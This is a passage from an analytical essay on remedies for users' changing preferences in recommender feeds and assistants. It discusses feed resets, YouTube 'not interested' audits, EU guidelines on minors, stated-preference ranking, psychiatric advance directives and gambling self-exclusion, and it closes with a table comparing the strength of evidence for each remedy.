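A reset suits someone whose old record is mostly misleading, and it doesn't affect stable users, who needn't use it. It removes too much for Tom, because the feed would lose its record of his taste in music videos along with his interest in brisket. It's worse for people whose preferences fluctuate, since they will probably want the old feed back. A reset also clears only the past. If Maya, who is recovering from anorexia, resets her feed in June and lingers on one diet video in July, the feed can start learning the old interest again. No published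 trial seems to have followed people after a reset to see how long the effect lasted.

Feedback buttons are more precise. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, audited YouTube's controls for the Mozilla Foundation, using data from 22,722 volunteers. According to Engadget, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, compared with 29% for removing a video from the watch history, 12% for "dislike" and about 11% for "not interested". Some participants had resorted to watching videos while logged out.

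*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024), a newer audit, found a much more favourable result. Its automated accounts each watched many videos on one topic, then used a single method to try to remove that topic from their recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average, but it had little effect on the suggestions beside a video.

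YouTube may have improved the button between the two audits, but the methods also differed. The automated accounts had one interest to remove and pressed the button repeatedly, while Mozilla's volunteers had years of mixed history and went on watching as usual. The button may therefore work for someone who is persistent and wants to drop a whole subject. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% didn't know the button existed.

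With barbecue, religion and gambling as the topics, the same design could test whether people are equally free to revise different preferences.

### The European Union's guidelines on minors

Regulators have begun to ask for such tools. In July, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on how platforms should protect minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Under these guidelines, minors should be able to reset their recommended feeds "completely and permanently". When a minor reports or hides something, platforms should promptly make a lasting change to the minor's recommendations and make similar content less visible too.

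Under the guidelines, platforms should also prioritise explicit signals, such as topics a minor has chosen, survey answers and "show me less". They should use implicit signals, such as viewing time and click-through rates, only after assessing whether this is in the minor's best interests. The guidelines also recommend nudging minors to search for new content after a certain amount of interaction with the recommender. That could help the fourteen-year-old whose feed has never shown her the music she would now like.

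"Permanently" presumably means that the deleted history doesn't come back. A recommender that keeps tracking a child's behaviour can still infer the same interest again, so a reset without the shift to explicit signals would do little for a child with a compulsion.

The European Commission's guidelines are voluntary (*Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors*, 2025), but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms meet their legal duty to protect minors. They don't apply to micro and small enterprises.

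Enforcement has so far concentrated on TikTok. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) lists three sets of preliminary findings in 2026, on addictive design in February, the protection of minors in July and "rabbit holes" in November. The November findings address the same problem as the guidelines, but they rest on the duties of very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to all their users. The Commission objects, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), that when someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, the system treats this as "positive signs of interest" and recommends more.

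TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The preliminary findings are allegations about risk and don't yet provide evidence that resets or explicit signals have improved any child's feed.

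### Asking people what they want

The case for explicit signals is strongest when what people click on conflicts with what they want on reflection. For example, the student who keeps watching gaming clips at night can say she wants to stop, long before her behaviour shows it.

One study the guidelines cite, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025), tested what would happen if a feed relied on such statements. The researchers asked Twitter users about posts the platform's algorithm had picked for them and posts from a chronological feed. The algorithm, which favoured posts likely to get clicks, likes and replies, amplified angry posts that attacked the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts it picked. When the researchers re-ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the feed contained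 less anger and hostility.

It may also have contained less disagreement, because people tended to prefer posts from their own side. That could be a loss for someone whose moral views are starting to change. Before she stopped believing, Esther would have told a feed that she didn't want posts by people who had left her church. The study took place at a single point in time, so it can't show whether people still endorsed their answers a month later.

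Asking everybody regularly would be wasteful. If 100 of a service's 1,000 users change their minds each year and it asks everyone once a month, it asks 120 questions for every change it finds. It could instead ask only after several bad predictions in a row, so that most stable users would not be asked. This would work well with a method like PEARL, but only with a much stricter trigger than one that fires in 40% of interactions.

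The studies that used phone prompts showed that people in crisis can answer questions. But the participants were research volunteers, often in hospital. Someone alone at two in the morning may find a question about her state of mind intrusive or lack the energy to answer it. Her answer might also be out of date within hours.

A service can reduce the burden by offering a one-tap choice and being cautious when the user doesn't answer. It also helps to ask how long an answer should last. The EU guidelines similarly recommend letting minors choose between temporary and permanent changes to their account settings. Offering both "hide this for tonight" and "hide this for good" would let a feed distinguish a fluctuation from a lasting change, which it can't do from the click alone.

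Asking doesn't help if the person's answer comes from the illness or the craving. In the middle of a binge, RTM might well have said that he wanted more free bets. It would have been better to ask him before the binge or afterwards.

### Advance directives in psychiatry

In a psychiatric advance directive, people who expect to become ill again write down, while they are well, which treatments they want and don't want. In a self-binding directive, they also instruct doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. According to Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, some people with bipolar disorder see this as the most rational response to a bad situation because they know how much damage their next mania is likely to do.

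Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) thought a "self-binding statement" was a good idea, 120 (13%) were undecided and 90 (10%) were against it.

The researchers analysed the reasons 565 of them gave. Among supporters, 89% described a clear shift to distorted thinking when they were unwell. Of the 65 opponents, 26 said their thinking when ill was still valid, and about half raised practical problems. Supporters were somewhat more likely than opponents to have been detained in hospital against their will (36% compared with 25%), so their support doesn't seem to come from ignorance of what forced treatment is like.

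The 77% probably overstates support among people with bipolar disorder as a whole. Only 5.6% of the mailing list completed the survey, counting carers, and those who gave reasons were mostly well-educated white British women. The question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have encouraged agreement. Most respondents were presumably well at the time, so the survey mainly records what people think when they are well, which is also when they would write such a statement.

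Later research on self-binding directives has mostly collected more opinions. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 17 service users, relatives and professionals in Germany. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares research of this kind from three European countries. Such studies can improve the design of a directive, but they can't show whether people who have one fare better.

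Ordinary advance directives, which don't bind the patient, have stronger evidence. In a French randomised trial by Tinland and colleagues (2022), 394 people with severe mental illness got either a peer worker's help to write a directive or usual care. Over the following year, 27% of those offered help and 40% of those in usual care went into hospital against their will. An earlier English trial of joint crisis plans, which patients write with their clinicians, found no significant effect. The peer workers' support may therefore have mattered as much as the document.

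### Whether an earlier self may bind a later one

The obvious objection is that the person who signs the directive has no right to overrule the person who later refuses treatment. People can change their minds about lithium, just as they can about religion or eating meat, so a doctor who follows the old instruction may be enforcing an outdated preference.

Bipolar disorder is a fairly good case for binding directives because the change is usually temporary. When an episode ends, the person typically returns to the views they held when they wrote the directive, and has to live with the consequences. Many of the survey's respondents had also been in both states several times, so they knew what they were overruling. Esther, by contrast, had never experienced losing her faith when she asked, at 22, to be talked out of losing it, and her doubts didn't pass.

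According to Gergel and colleagues, the main worry about this answer is how to be sure, when a directive takes effect, that the person has really lost the capacity to decide. Directives are meant to work early, before the damage is done, so a person who is merely cheerful and has sensibly decided to change medication could look like they are starting an episode. The UN's disability rights committee wants to abolish involuntary treatment and doesn't accept the idea that a person's capacity to decide can be impaired. Many patients in the survey disagree with the committee, but their support for directives justifies at most letting people opt in, not binding the minority who regard their thinking when ill as their own.

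### Carrying the idea to software

Gambling self-exclusion is the closest existing equivalent to advance instructions. In Great Britain, people can use the free service GAMSTOP to block themselves from all licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and they can't cancel the block early. The scheme needs no prediction or diagnosis, and people with stable preferences who never sign up lose nothing.

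Self-exclusion doesn't cover unlicensed sites, and a block on betting doesn't guarantee an end to marketing, as Paddy Power's customers found. Its benefit is also hard to measure. People sign up when they are determined to stop, often after unusually bad losses, so many would have gambled less in the following months anyway.

Screen-time limits are an example of a tool that doesn't bind users at all. In its February findings on TikTok, the European Commission said that the app's time management tools didn't seem effective because they were "easy to dismiss" and added little friction. Users who can dismiss a limit with one tap can still act on the impulse it was meant to restrain.

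A delay is a compromise between these two. A user who told a feed to hide diet videos, or an assistant to refuse junk food orders, could cancel the instruction at any time, but the cancellation would take effect a day later. A day is longer than most episodes of intense suicidal desire. A one-day delay would do little against mania, which can last for weeks, so people with bipolar disorder might choose a longer delay or name a friend who has to agree.

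The objection about earlier selves is much weaker here, because no patient is being restrained and a person who has truly changed loses only a day. Someone like Alice, who wanted her assistant to refuse her burgers, could set such a rule for evenings only, and the assistant could ask her every few months whether she still wanted it. The remaining risk is that the software would ignore the rule, as assistants using HabitusMem usually did when a user had withdrawn a preference. A blocking list outside the language model would be more dependable than a note in its memory.

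None of these remedies deals with response noise, which calls for reacting less to each answer.

| Remedy | Instability it suits | Cost to stable users | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving old behaviour less weight | Gradual lasting change | Noisier recommendations, especially for occasional users | Moderate for average accuracy, weak for people who changed |
| Forgetting after errors (PEARL) | Lasting change in people who used to be predictable | Very small if few others change, larger if many do | Weak: simulated changes only |
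| Resetting a feed | Lasting change across many interests | None unless they use it | Very weak: no trial of how long it lasts |
| "Not interested" buttons | Lasting change on one subject | None unless they use them | Moderate, but two audits of YouTube disagree |
| Ranking by stated preference | Momentary choices that conflict with considered preferences | Time spent answering, and perhaps less exposure to other views | Moderate for what people see, weak for lasting benefit |
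| Psychiatric advance directives | Fluctuation with illness | None unless they write one | Moderate: randomised trials with mixed results |
| Self-binding directives | Fluctuation with illness, if the person returns to the earlier view | None unless they write one | Weak: surveys and interviews |
| Self-exclusion and delayed cancellation | Momentary choices that conflict with considered preferences | None unless they opt in | Weak for self-exclusion, none for delays in feeds or assistants |
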